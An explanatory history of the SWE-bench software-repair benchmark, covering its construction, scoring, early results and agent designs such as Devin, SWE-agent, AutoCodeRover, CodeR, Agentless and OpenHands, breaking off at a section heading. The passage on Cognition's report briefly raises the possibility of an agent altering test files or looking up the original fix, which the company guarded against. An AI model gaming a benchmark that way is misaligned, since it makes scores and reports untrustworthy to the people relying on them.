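# SWE-bench: how an academic coding benchmark became a target for AI developers

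## How SWE-bench was built and how it scores a model (2023)

SWE-bench is a test of whether AI systems can repair real software. It contains 2,294 tasks, each from the history of a widely used program in the Python language. The system under test receives a written complaint about the program, together with the program's code, and has to change the code so that the complaint no longer applies. The program's own automatic tests then show whether the change works. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023, and Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, described how they had built it and how badly the language models of the day did on it. (Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and code to produce more of the same.)

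In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems that work in different ways. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by score. Developers use these scores to decide which changes to a model to keep, so a popular benchmark can influence what they build next. SWE-bench became popular enough to have this influence, and within two years its scores were a standard part of announcements of new AI models.

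SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Each project on GitHub has a repository, which holds its files and a record of past changes. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an issue, which is a public ticket with a title, a description and comments. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, which proposes changes to particular lines, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. The change is written as a patch, a text file listing which lines to delete and which to add. Well-run projects also keep unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the software on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. For example, a unit test might check that a function that adds one to every number in a list turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4.

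### What coding benchmarks asked before 2023

The list function comes from HumanEval, the standard coding benchmark when SWE-bench appeared. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval to measure Codex, an OpenAI model whose descendants power the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Each of the benchmark's 164 problems gives the opening line of a single function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Codex got the list function right in about nine attempts out of ten. It correctly wrote a function that sums the odd numbers in the even positions of a list in about one attempt out of six, and one that reverses a simple letter-shuffling code in about one out of two hundred. With one attempt per problem, it solved 28.8% of the whole set.

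Chen and colleagues scored the answers by running them against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. The usual alternative was to measure how closely the model's code resembled a reference answer, but two programs can look different and do the same job. They also found that their model's wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones did. SWE-bench adopted the principle of scoring by running tests.

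*Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, lists among HumanEval's limits its small size, its restriction to algorithmic puzzles in Python, and its public test cases, which can end up in a model's training data. Jimenez and colleagues objected mainly that most such problems are self-contained and take only a few lines to solve. Fixing a bug in a real project can mean searching a large repository and working out how functions in different files affect one another. HumanEval's problems required neither. John Yang, one of SWE-bench's two lead authors, had already worked on an interactive version of HumanEval. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), he described such problems as realistic for interview-style coding puzzles but not for what programmers do day to day.

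Cost was also a factor. Yang said that OpenAI had paid people to write HumanEval's tests, but the SWE-bench team could not afford to, so they looked for existing tests. GitHub had plenty, because programmers who fix a bug often add a test in the same pull request to show that the bug is gone.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues chose 12 repositories from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that popular projects are better maintained and more thoroughly tested. The 12 include Django, a framework for building websites; SymPy, which does algebra; scikit-learn, for machine learning; and Matplotlib, for drawing charts. The team first collected all 93,139 pull requests from these projects.

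The second stage kept only merged pull requests that resolved at least one issue and changed the project's test files. A script identified these issues by searching each pull request for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407 candidates.

In the third stage, the team ran each candidate's tests twice. They first installed the project as it stood just before the pull request, added only the new tests, and ran them. They then added the rest of the pull request, which contained the fix, and ran the tests again. The team kept a candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. These fail-to-pass tests are evidence that a fix deals with the issue. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, help detect fixes that break something else. The human programmer's fix became the gold patch, the reference solution for the task.

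This stage also removed candidates that would not install or run, and those whose tests call a function or class introduced by the gold patch, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. The team detected these missing names by looking for two types of error message in the first test run. This method does not catch every other unstated detail a test might depend on. In all, the stage removed about four in five candidates, leaving 2,294 tasks, or roughly one in forty of the pull requests originally collected.

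More than half of the tasks left after filtering come from two projects, Django (850) and SymPy (386), so a model's SWE-bench score depends largely on how well it does on those two. Flask, a smaller web framework than Django, supplies 11.

According to Yang, he and Carlos Jimenez sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023, and finding the tasks was not hard. The team spent the next three or four months making the results reproducible. Old versions of a program need old versions of the other software they rely on, so the team worked out a suitable setup for each release of each project by hand. Jimenez wanted to use Docker, a tool that packs a program together with everything it needs to run, but Yang thought it too heavy. They chose a lighter tool, which Yang later called a nightmare for reproducibility. The SWE-bench website now describes a Docker image for every task.

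Apart from these setups, the process was almost automatic, which made a large benchmark affordable for a university group. It also relied on filters, rather than a person reading each task, to make sure the tasks were fair. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* offered a human-validated subset as a more reliable measure.

### One task from issue to verdict

The task sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713 concerns Sphinx, which produces documentation from notes that programmers write inside their code. Its napoleon extension handles two common styles of these notes and has a setting, napoleon_use_param, that controls how a function's inputs appear. The sphinxcontrib-napoleon documentation, *sphinxcontrib.napoleon package*, shows the inputs as bullet points under one heading when the setting is off. When it is on, the type of each input gets its own field. A user reported that napoleon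 did not properly format a section titled "Other Parameters" when the setting was on. The report included the code the user suspected, examples for reproducing the error, and version numbers.

A model attempting a SWE-bench task gets the text of the issue, any comments posted on it before work on the fix began, and the repository as it stood at that time. It does not see the gold patch or the new tests, and it answers with a patch. Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, which they had made by further training an open model, CodeLlama, on 19,000 issues and fixes from other projects. The input was 1,558 lines long and included the full contents of the files that needed changing.

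SWE-Llama found the right function and changed it, but the new code behaved as if the setting were always on. The gold patch checks the setting first and then copies the way napoleon already treats ordinary parameters. To score the attempt, the evaluation software resets the repository to its old state, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. If a patch is malformed, the software tries a simple automatic repair before rejecting it. One of the Sphinx tests produces documentation with the setting off and compares it with the correct text. The two did not match, so the test failed and the task counted as unresolved.

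A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes, and a missing result counts as a failure. A model's score is its resolve rate, the share of tasks it resolves. In its best main result, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 110 of the 2,294 tasks, or 4.8%.

A task from Astropy, an astronomy package, shows what the pass-to-pass tests are for. Astropy could read a certain type of data file only if its commands were in uppercase, and a user asked for lowercase to work too. The gold patch makes the program ignore case. Claude 2 instead rewrote the search pattern in lowercase, so uppercase commands no longer matched. Its patch failed the one fail-to-pass test and broke tests that had passed before. On other tasks, 26 of Claude 2's patches passed every fail-to-pass test but failed at least one pass-to-pass test, so they would have counted as successes if only the fail-to-pass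 tests had been used.

Jimenez and colleagues give both averages and medians for the size of a task, and they differ a good deal:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the issue | 195 words | 140 words |
| Files in the repository | 3,010 | just under 1,900 |
| Lines of code in the repository | 438,000 | about 400,000 |
| Lines changed by the gold patch | 32.8 | about 15 |
| Functions changed by the gold patch | 3 | 1 |
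| Fail-to-pass tests | 9.1 | 1 |

The average gold patch touches 1.7 files, but a few very large changes pull the averages up; the longest runs to 5,888 lines. A typical task requires a small edit in one place, and the hard part is finding that place and understanding what depends on it. The test counts in the last row of the table affect how far the score can be trusted. In about 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the model has solved the issue, while the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests to check that nothing else has changed.

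### Why the first scores were so low

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Claude 2 could read 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far less than a repository of 438,000 lines contains. Jimenez and colleagues therefore tried two ways of choosing which files to show the model.

The realistic retrieval method used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It used the issue as the query and added the highest-ranking files to the model's input until it was full. The other method, called "oracle" retrieval, gave the model exactly the files that the gold patch edits. A programmer starting on a bug doesn't have that information, so the oracle results show what a model could do if the right files had already been found.

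| Model | Resolved with BM25 | Resolved with the right files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 4.00% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 3.00% |
| GPT-4 (on a quarter of the tasks) | 0.00% | 1.74% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.20% | 0.52% |

Poor search accounts for part of the gap. With room for 27,000 tokens, BM25 found all the necessary files in about 40% of tasks and none of them in roughly half. Yet showing the models more text made them perform worse. Raising the limit from 13,000 tokens to 50,000 increased the share of tasks with every necessary file in view from 26% to 46%, but Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The extra files seem to have made the relevant lines harder to find. Even when Claude 2 was shown only the lines that the gold patch changes and 15 lines on either side, its resolve rate rose only to 5.9%.

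Many answers failed because they were not valid patches. In the main oracle results, only 1,078 of Claude 2's patches, equal to 47% of the number of tasks, could be applied to the code. Of these, 471 passed no fail-to-pass test but broke nothing, and another 436 passed no fail-to-pass test and also broke something. The models also tended to write shorter, simpler changes than the human programmers had. Some issues, including 32% of those from Matplotlib, contained screenshots, which the models in these experiments could not view.

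The crude test procedure limited the models, so Claude 2's score of 1.96% reflected the procedure as well as the model. Each model had to produce one patch in a single reply. It could not open another file, run the program to reproduce the bug, or try its fix against the existing tests and revise it, as a programmer normally would. Jimenez and colleagues presented their baselines as the simplest approach to the problem and noted that feedback from running the code might help.

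### What the authors hoped for and what they warned about

The SWE-bench paper argued that language models needed benchmarks closer to real applications "to help shape their future development and usage", and described progress on SWE-bench as a step towards more practical and autonomous models. Using a benchmark to shape development is subject to Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart originally argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something.

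The researchers saw adding new tasks as one safeguard against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Because collecting tasks took so little human work, anyone could repeat the process on newer pull requests and test a model on issues that arose after its training had ended. This is a sensible precaution for a benchmark made entirely of public material, but it helps only if somebody keeps collecting tasks and developers agree to switch to them.

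Jimenez and colleagues also checked whether contamination had already affected their results. Models that were recalling fixes from their training data should do better on old tasks than on recent ones. Given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of those from 2023. ChatGPT-3.5 and the larger SWE-Llama did slightly better on the newer tasks, while GPT-4 resolved 1.63% of the older tasks and none of the newer ones. The researchers found this largely reassuring and concluded that models were unlikely to be cheating by reproducing later versions of the code.

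This evidence is weak, however. Only 244 tasks date from 2023, and Claude 2 solved about ten of them, too few to reveal a modest advantage on older tasks. GPT-4 attempted only 61 of the 2023 tasks and, at its success rate on earlier tasks, would have been expected to solve one. Results for 2023 models also offer no assurance about later models, whose developers would collect training data after the benchmark and its solutions had been online for some time.

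The SWE-bench paper acknowledges that all the tasks are in Python and expresses the hope of extending the method to other languages. It also warns that running tests is not enough to guarantee reliable code, because the models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. One example comes from Requests, a package for fetching web pages, where a particular kind of text in a command caused a crash. SWE-Llama's patch converted the text with a basic Python function and passed every test, so the issue counted as resolved. The gold patch used a helper from the project's own code that covers further cases. The paper calls the model's success "lucky" and doubts that a human reviewer would have welcomed its patch.

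SWE-bench's creators left the choice of method open. Each task specifies the issue, the code and the tests, but not how a system should resolve the issue, so they saw the benchmark as a fair way to compare approaches such as better search, longer inputs and decision-making agents. They expressly encouraged others to try agents, here meaning programs in which a model takes one action at a time and sees the result before choosing the next. Yang remembers people commenting at the release that the task seemed impossible, and that they did not know if models would ever be able to "do GitHub".

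## The first agents built for SWE-bench: SWE-agent and Devin (early 2024)

Few people paid attention to SWE-bench in its first five months. That changed in March 2024, when the start-up Cognition launched an AI agent named Devin and set off an arms race over the benchmark, according to *State of code evals after SWE-bench*, a Latent Space podcast episode with John Yang. Walden Yan of Cognition had emailed Yang two weeks before the launch to say "we have a good number". Three weeks after it, Yang and his colleagues at Princeton released their own agent, SWE-agent, with a similar score.

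SWE-agent and Devin both worked on a task in steps instead of producing a patch in a single reply, an approach the SWE-bench paper had encouraged others to try.

### SWE-bench Lite

Working in steps costs more than a single reply because the model reads and writes more text at every step. *How do AI software engineering agents work?* (Gergely, 2024) put the cost of running SWE-agent at around $2 per issue. At that price, one pass through all 2,294 tasks costs about $4,600, and a team improving an agent needs many passes.

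In March 2024 the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 test tasks and 23 development tasks. Running the 300 test tasks would cost about $600. On the SWE-bench website, the team explains that it wanted to make evaluation cheaper, speed up development and make it easier for research groups to start using the benchmark. It recommends reporting Lite scores instead of full ones when computing costs are a concern.

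To make the subset, they removed issues that contained images or outside links or had fewer than 40 words. They also removed tasks whose tests check error messages, and tasks whose gold patch edits more than one file, changes more than three separate passages, or creates or deletes a file. They then drew the 300 tasks at random from those that remained.

They intended Lite to keep the full benchmark's range of difficulty, but these rules made it easier. SWE-agent's best version resolved 18.0% of Lite and 12.47% of the full set, so scores on the two are not comparable. Two projects, Django and SymPy, also supply 191 of Lite's 300 tasks (64%), compared with 54% of the full benchmark.

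### Devin's score and how Cognition measured it

Cognition was about four months old when its chief executive, Scott Wu, announced Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described an agent with a code editor, a web browser and a shell for running typed commands. Videos showed Devin building a website, training a model and doing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The main numerical evidence was Devin's score on SWE-bench, where it resolved 13.86% of the issues it attempted.

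Cognition published the details three days later in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). To save time, the company had tested Devin on 570 tasks, a random quarter of the benchmark, and Devin had resolved 79. For each task, Devin received a standard prompt and the text of the issue, and nobody helped it after that. Cognition installed the software in advance and limited each run to 45 minutes. It also deleted the project's later history and the link to GitHub from Devin's copy of the repository, since either could have revealed the real fix. When Devin stopped, Cognition restored the test files in case Devin had altered them, collected the remaining changes as a patch, and ran the benchmark's tests.

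Cognition compared this result with Claude 2's 2023 scores of 1.96% with file retrieval and 4.80% when given the right files. The first score is the closer comparison because Devin had to find the files itself. Neither comparison shows how much of the improvement came from the agent's design, because Claude 2 was an older model answering in a single reply, and outsiders did not know how Devin worked.

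Working in steps seems to have helped Devin. Of its successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes. In one scikit-learn task, the line of code suggested in the issue used a variable before it was defined. Devin copied the line, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected it. Larger changes were harder. Another scikit-learn task required adding the same option to all of the project's datasets, and Devin failed because it missed two.

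In a separate experiment on 100 tasks, Cognition gave Devin the final tests along with the issue, and the success rate rose to 23%. One of the newly solved tasks, from Django, had a test that checked for the exact wording of an error message. Cognition concluded that no system could score 100% on SWE-bench without seeing the tests. The rules for Lite exclude such tasks, but the full benchmark kept them.

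Cognition also acknowledged that the models inside Devin had been trained on data that included these popular repositories, as had competing models. An agent with internet access could also look up the original fix, so the company read through Devin's successful runs and found no case of this.

### Press, investors and critics

The press coverage was enthusiastic. Bloomberg Law published *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* (2024) on the day of the launch. The headline refers to medals the founders won in programming contests. Gergely, in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, wrote that the launch drew almost as much attention from developers as ChatGPT's in 2022, but thought the media campaign went too far. Devin had failed on six out of seven issues, and most people could judge it only from videos. In *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video*, sallysliu (2025)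 later examined the 15 people whose endorsements Cognition had reposted on launch day, and found signs that only five had tried the product.

Investors were also keen. Cognition had raised $21 million at a valuation of $350 million earlier in the year. *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation* (Mollman, 2024) reported that by the end of March the company had turned down offers at $1 billion and was discussing a deal at up to $2 billion, although it had no real revenue. The article also quoted the venture capitalist David Sacks, who expected Devin to "demo really well" but thought that work on existing code would be much harder. The Information then reported, in *Six-Month-Old AI Coding Startup Valued at $2 Billion by Founders Fund*, that the deal had gone through, with $175 million of new money, even though Cognition had appeared to "flub" the launch.

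In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, published a detailed rebuttal of the launch's Upwork video. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* summarized his criticisms. The client had asked for instructions on how to run certain models on a rented Amazon server, but Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which did not mention the instructions, so Devin did a different job. The video also showed Devin finding and fixing a bug, but the bug was in a file that Devin had written itself. Devin's attempt took many hours, while Brown did what the client had asked for in about half an hour. Brown objected to the claim that Devin had earned money on Upwork and to the title "AI software engineer", but as a commenter on Hacker News pointed out, he did not say that Devin was useless.

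These criticisms did not apply to the SWE-bench result. Cognition had published its scoring code and Devin's patches, so anyone could rerun the tests on the patches, though they could not rerun Devin itself. The result was also less flattering than the videos, since it implied that Devin would fail on about 86% of real issues. When Devin became widely available, the research group Answer.AI gave it more than 20 tasks of its own, and a member of the group described the trial in hamel.dev's *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. TweakTown's headline was *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. That failure rate is almost the same as on SWE-bench, although the trial was too small to be strong evidence.

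### How SWE-agent works

According to Gergely, the Princeton team began work on SWE-agent in October 2023, the month they released the benchmark, with only Yang and Carlos Jimenez on the project full time. The agent was therefore not a reply to Devin. Yang's team announced it on the SWE-bench project page on 2 April 2024 and made its code public.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) started from a comparison with human programmers, who seldom do large jobs in a bare shell and instead use editors that mark mistakes and make it easy to move around a project. A language model needs a different kind of help. People can skim past what they don't need, but every line a model receives takes up part of its limited input and may distract it. The team therefore designed what they called an agent-computer interface, which consists of the commands the model can use and the form in which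 it sees their results. This interface is a large part of SWE-agent's scaffold, the software around a model that turns it into an agent.

SWE-agent begins a run by giving the model a description of the commands, a complete example of a successful run, the issue, and some general tips. The model replies with a thought (a short note on what to do next) and one command. SWE-agent runs the command and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats. If a reply is in the wrong format, SWE-agent sends an error message and asks for another. The run ends when the model submits its work or has used up a budget of $4. SWE-agent then turns any edits the model has made into a patch.

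Ordinary shell commands still work, but the team added simpler ones for the jobs that models found hardest:

- **Searching.** One command finds files by name, another searches for a word in a single file, and a third searches a whole directory. The directory search lists only the names of the matching files and the number of matches in each. In the notes that came with the first release of SWE-agent, the team explained that showing more of the text around each match had confused the model. If a search has more than 50 results, the model sees none of them and has to try a narrower search.
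- **Reading.** The file viewer shows up to 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a given line.
- **Editing.** The model names a range of lines and supplies the new text. The viewer then shows the changed passage, so the model does not need another command to see what it has done.

In one example, the model had part of a 3,093-line SymPy file open. It wrote that the code needed to check whether all the powers in an equation were the same. It then gave a command to edit lines 404 to 407, followed by the replacement code, and immediately received the new version. In a plain shell, it would have had to rewrite the whole file or write a complicated search-and-replace command, then run another command to see the result.

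The editor also rejects invalid edits. After each change to a Python file, SWE-agent runs a linter, a program that looks for mistakes such as bad indentation and undefined names. If the edit introduced a mistake, SWE-agent undoes the edit and shows the model the error, the rejected code, and the original code. When the team removed the description of the error from this message, the model sometimes misdiagnosed its mistake, and without the rejected code it was more likely to repeat the same edit.

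This safeguard makes some sensible changes harder, because they pass through a stage where the code is invalid. A programmer who wants to remove an input from a function might delete it from the function's first line and then from the code below. SWE-agent rejects the first edit because the code below still refers to the input, so the model has to make the edits in reverse order or combine them into one.

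Finally, SWE-agent keeps the results of the five most recent commands in full and reduces each earlier result to a single line. The model still has a record of what it did, but its input does not fill up with outdated copies of files.

In more than half of the successful runs, the model began by writing and running a short program to reproduce the bug. It then searched for the code responsible and alternated between editing and testing. The median successful run took 12 steps and cost $1.21, while unsuccessful runs averaged 21 steps and $2.52. A larger budget would probably not have helped many of the unsuccessful runs, because 93% of the successful ones ended before the budget ran out.

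### What the interface added

SWE-agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. The team had announced 12.29% in April. The best system that retrieved files and answered in a single reply had resolved 3.8%, using Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

| System | Model | Full SWE-bench | Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| File retrieval, one reply | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 2.67% |
| File retrieval, one reply | Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 4.33% |
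| Agent with a plain shell | GPT-4 Turbo | not tested | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | 18.00% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | 13.00% |

On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 2.67% to 11% when it could work in steps in a plain shell instead of giving a single reply. The special interface added another 7 points, a slightly smaller gain. Each resolved task also cost more, averaging $1.67 with SWE-agent compared with $0.13 with retrieval.

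Yang and colleagues also report a larger advantage for SWE-agent over the shell, 10.7 points, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had seen an example of a successful run. The advantage was 7 points when both agents saw the example and 9 points when neither did (16.3% against 7.3%).

The ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo when both used retrieval, but lower when both used SWE-agent, which the team had developed using GPT-4 Turbo. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, rather than the model alone.

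To find out which parts of the interface mattered, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time. All used GPT-4 Turbo on Lite, where one percentage point equals three tasks.

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Full system | 18.0% |
| No example of a successful run | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
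| All old output kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |

Removing the editor lowered the score most, leaving SWE-agent no better than the plain shell even though the model still had the search commands and the viewer. The syntax check added 3 percentage points, or nine tasks. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs had at least one failed edit, and failed edits were often followed by more. A model trying to make an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure.

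The most surprising result was that the model did worse with one-by-one search than with no special search commands. The team had modelled this search on ordinary code editors, which let the user step through the matches. A person stops on finding something useful, but the model often went through every match, using up its budget or filling its input. In the viewer tests, a whole file was too much for GPT-4 Turbo and 30 lines were too little. These results fit what Jimenez and colleagues had found in 2023, when giving Claude 2 more files lowered its score.

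The smallest differences in the table are less reliable, because the team found that the set of tasks SWE-agent solved could change considerably from one run to the next. SWE-agent solved five fewer tasks without the example and seven fewer without the search commands. The effects of the editor and of one-by-one search are much larger, at 23 and 18 tasks.

All these versions used the same model, yet their scores ranged from 10.3% to 18%, so some of what had looked like an inability to fix software was difficulty with the tools. A university group or a small company could therefore raise its score by improving the interface, which cost far less than training a model. The best interface also depends on the model's weaknesses. With SWE-agent's commands, GPT-4 Turbo did not have to count lines or write long shell commands. Later models needed less of this help, as the team's simpler mini-SWE-agent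 would show.

The team had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort the agent's failures on Lite by cause. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 87% of a test sample. About half of the failures (52%) were fixes that did not work or were too narrow, and another 23.4% came from a series of failed edits.

### An agent tuned for the benchmark by its authors

Six of SWE-agent's seven authors had also written the SWE-bench paper. Gergely reports that the team designed the agent to score highly on SWE-bench, which is why its first version supported only Python. It takes an issue and returns a patch, as the benchmark requires, and the team deliberately gave users no way to step in during a run.

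The team tuned the agent on SWE-bench's development split, a group of tasks that do not count towards the score. They first studied how it behaved on a few hand-picked tasks and changed the interface whenever they saw the model struggle. They then tried eight combinations of settings on 37 randomly chosen development tasks, varying the length of the viewer (100 or 200 lines), the history (full or trimmed) and the randomness of the model's replies (more or less). GPT-4 Turbo's average score ranged from 8.7% to 15.1%, and the team used the best combination for the real test.

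This procedure guards against fitting an agent to particular test tasks, but not against fitting it to the kind of task in SWE-bench. Results on HumanEvalFix, a benchmark of short debugging problems, suggest that the design was also useful elsewhere. SWE-agent solved 87.7% of the Python problems and slightly more of those in JavaScript and Java, while GPT-4 without the agent had solved about half in each language. These problems are still bugs with tests, however, so the results are little evidence of how well SWE-agent would do the rest of a programmer's work.

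The team also repeated the 2023 check for contamination and found that SWE-agent did no better on older tasks. It resolved 23% of the Lite tasks from 2023 and 17% of those from before 2020, though only 30 tasks date from 2023.

Press reports treated the two agents as rivals. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition* compared Princeton's free SWE-agent, which scored 12.29%, with Devin, a $21 million start-up's closed agent, which scored 13.86%. The scores were too close to show which agent was better, because Devin's came from a sample of 570 tasks and had a margin of error of about two and a half points either way. Anyone could download SWE-agent, change a command and run the benchmark again, which gave it an advantage over Devin. Other teams soon entered with rival scaffolds. OpenAI noted that by 5 August 2024 the best agents on the leaderboard had reached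 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite.

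## Competing agent designs on the public leaderboard (2024)

SWE-agent left almost every decision to the model, including which file to open, when to run a test and when to stop. Most scaffolds that other teams built in 2024 left fewer of these decisions to the model, either by giving it more precise search tools or by fixing the order of the work in advance. AutoCodeRover, CodeR, Agentless and OpenHands are the easiest to compare because their papers describe their methods in detail and report scores on SWE-bench Lite.

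### AutoCodeRover: search by program structure

SWE-agent searches a repository as a collection of text files. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues argued in *AutoCodeRover* (2024) that this ignores the structure of a program. Python code consists largely of functions and classes, and a class groups related functions, called methods, under one name. Software can turn the code into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how these units are nested.

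AutoCodeRover gives the model seven commands for searching this map, such as finding a class or a method within a class. A search for a class returns only an outline with the names of its methods, while a search for a method returns its full code, so the model reads little unneeded code. The model picks likely names from the issue, sends several searches at once, reads the results and decides whether to search again, for up to ten rounds. A second agent then writes the patch and has three tries to produce a valid one.

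In one task, a Django user wanted the ModelChoiceField form field to show the rejected value in its error message. The model looked up this class and a similar one that already showed the value. It also searched for a "clean" method, which ModelChoiceField lacked, but the class's outline listed two other methods. The model read both, found the one that produced the error, and copied the similar class's approach. Its patch differed from the gold patch but passed the tests.

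With GPT-4 Turbo, AutoCodeRover resolved 57 of Lite's 300 tasks (19%) at an average cost of $0.43 per task, compared with 54 tasks at $2.51 for SWE-agent. (SWE-agent's own paper gives $1.67, but that average covers only the tasks it resolved.) On the full benchmark, AutoCodeRover resolved 285 tasks, one fewer than SWE-agent. On Lite, the two agents had 31 resolved tasks in common, while AutoCodeRover alone resolved another 26 and SWE-agent alone another 23. AutoCodeRover missed those 23 mainly because the model called search commands that did not exist, such as one for finding a file.

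Zhang and colleagues also read the patches that passed. Over three runs, AutoCodeRover had produced a passing patch for 78 Lite tasks, but only 51 of these tasks had a patch that did the same as the gold patch. Counting only those 51 would lower its three-run result from 26% to 17%. Nearly all the wrong patches changed the right method, so a programmer could still have used them to find the code that needed fixing.

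### CodeR: several agents and a fixed plan

An agent that chooses each step as it goes can lose track of its plan, and every extra tool makes the choice harder. *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Huawei, divides the work among five agents. All five use the same model, but each has its own instructions and only some of the commands. Most of the commands come from SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover.

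A manager reads the issue and picks a plan. In the standard plan, a reproducer writes a short program that triggers the bug, a fault localizer ranks the places where the bug might be, an editor changes the code, and a verifier runs tests. The plan also specifies which agent takes over after a success or a failure, and ordinary software enforces it, so the model cannot deviate from it. The team designed four plans but, to save money, used only the standard one and a shortcut for simple issues in its experiments.

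The fault localizer uses a long-established technique that compares what happens in failing and passing tests. A line of code is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly do not. This requires a failing test, which SWE-bench withholds. AutoCodeRover's creators had tried the technique by giving their agent the benchmark's own tests, which raised its score on Lite to 22%, but a real entry could not do this. CodeR uses the reproducer's program instead. It then combines the suspicion score with BM25, the word-matching formula from the original SWE-bench experiments:

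Score = λ × (suspicion from tests) + (1 − λ) × (word match with the issue)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. On 104 Lite tasks with usable test data, the precision of the top-ranked function was 6.6% with tests alone, 12.3% with word matching alone, and about 16.5% with both. Almost any mixture worked equally well, because each score mainly broke ties in the other, and the team set λ to 0.99.

CodeR resolved 85 Lite tasks (28.33%) with GPT-4 Turbo, at $3.09 per task. Chen and colleagues tested what the design contributed by removing parts of it and rerunning 50 tasks. The full system solved 11, a version without the separate agents and plans solved 5, and one without the fault localizer solved 7. Both parts seem to help, but with so few tasks the size of the effect is uncertain.

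### Agentless: no agent at all

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign asked whether the task needed an agent. They argued that models often misuse tools, choose poorly among many possible actions, and fail to recover from early mistakes. Their system calls the model in a fixed order and never lets it decide what to do next.

Agentless starts by narrowing down where the bug is. It gives the model the names of all files and folders, but no code, and the model lists the most suspicious files. A separate search looks for code similar in meaning to the issue. Agentless combines the two lists, keeps three files, and gives the model an outline of each, showing only class and function headings. The model chooses the relevant classes and functions, reads their code, and names the exact places to edit. Using outlines instead of whole files at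 this stage kept the correct location in 58% of tasks, compared with 54%, and reduced the cost per task from $0.15 to $0.02.

To repair the code, Agentless has the model write a passage to find and its replacement, so the model doesn't have to count lines. Agentless prompts the model for edit locations four times and generates ten patches each time. It then runs tests on the 40 candidate patches and submits one.

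An early version of Agentless resolved 27.33% of SWE-bench Lite. The revised version, using GPT-4o, resolved 96 tasks (32%), the best result at the time of any system with public code. It cost $0.70 per task. Several commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but at least one company had built its system on an earlier version of Agentless.

### OpenHands: a general platform

OpenHands began as OpenDevin, an open-source project inspired by Devin. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *OpenHands* as a platform on which anyone can build agents for many kinds of computer work. More than 188 people had contributed to it by then. The platform addressed the narrowness of SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, which could fix code but could not browse the web or talk to a user during a task.

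OpenHands's main agent, CodeActAgent, acts by writing code. At each step it can run a shell command, run Python, control a web browser or send the user a message. It works inside a Docker container, which protects the user's own files from mistakes. OpenHands records every action and result in a single history, which the agent reads before choosing its next step. The agent can also delegate part of a task to a specialized agent, such as one for browsing. New tools are ordinary Python functions, and the project added them only for tasks that were hard for models to do directly. The file-editing tools came from SWE-agent and Aider, another coding tool.

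CodeActAgent resolved 26% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $1.10 per task, and 22% with GPT-4o, at $1.72. With the same instructions, it also completed about 15% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of web browsing, and answered 52% of the questions in a graduate-level science test when it used Claude.

### Many attempts, one answer

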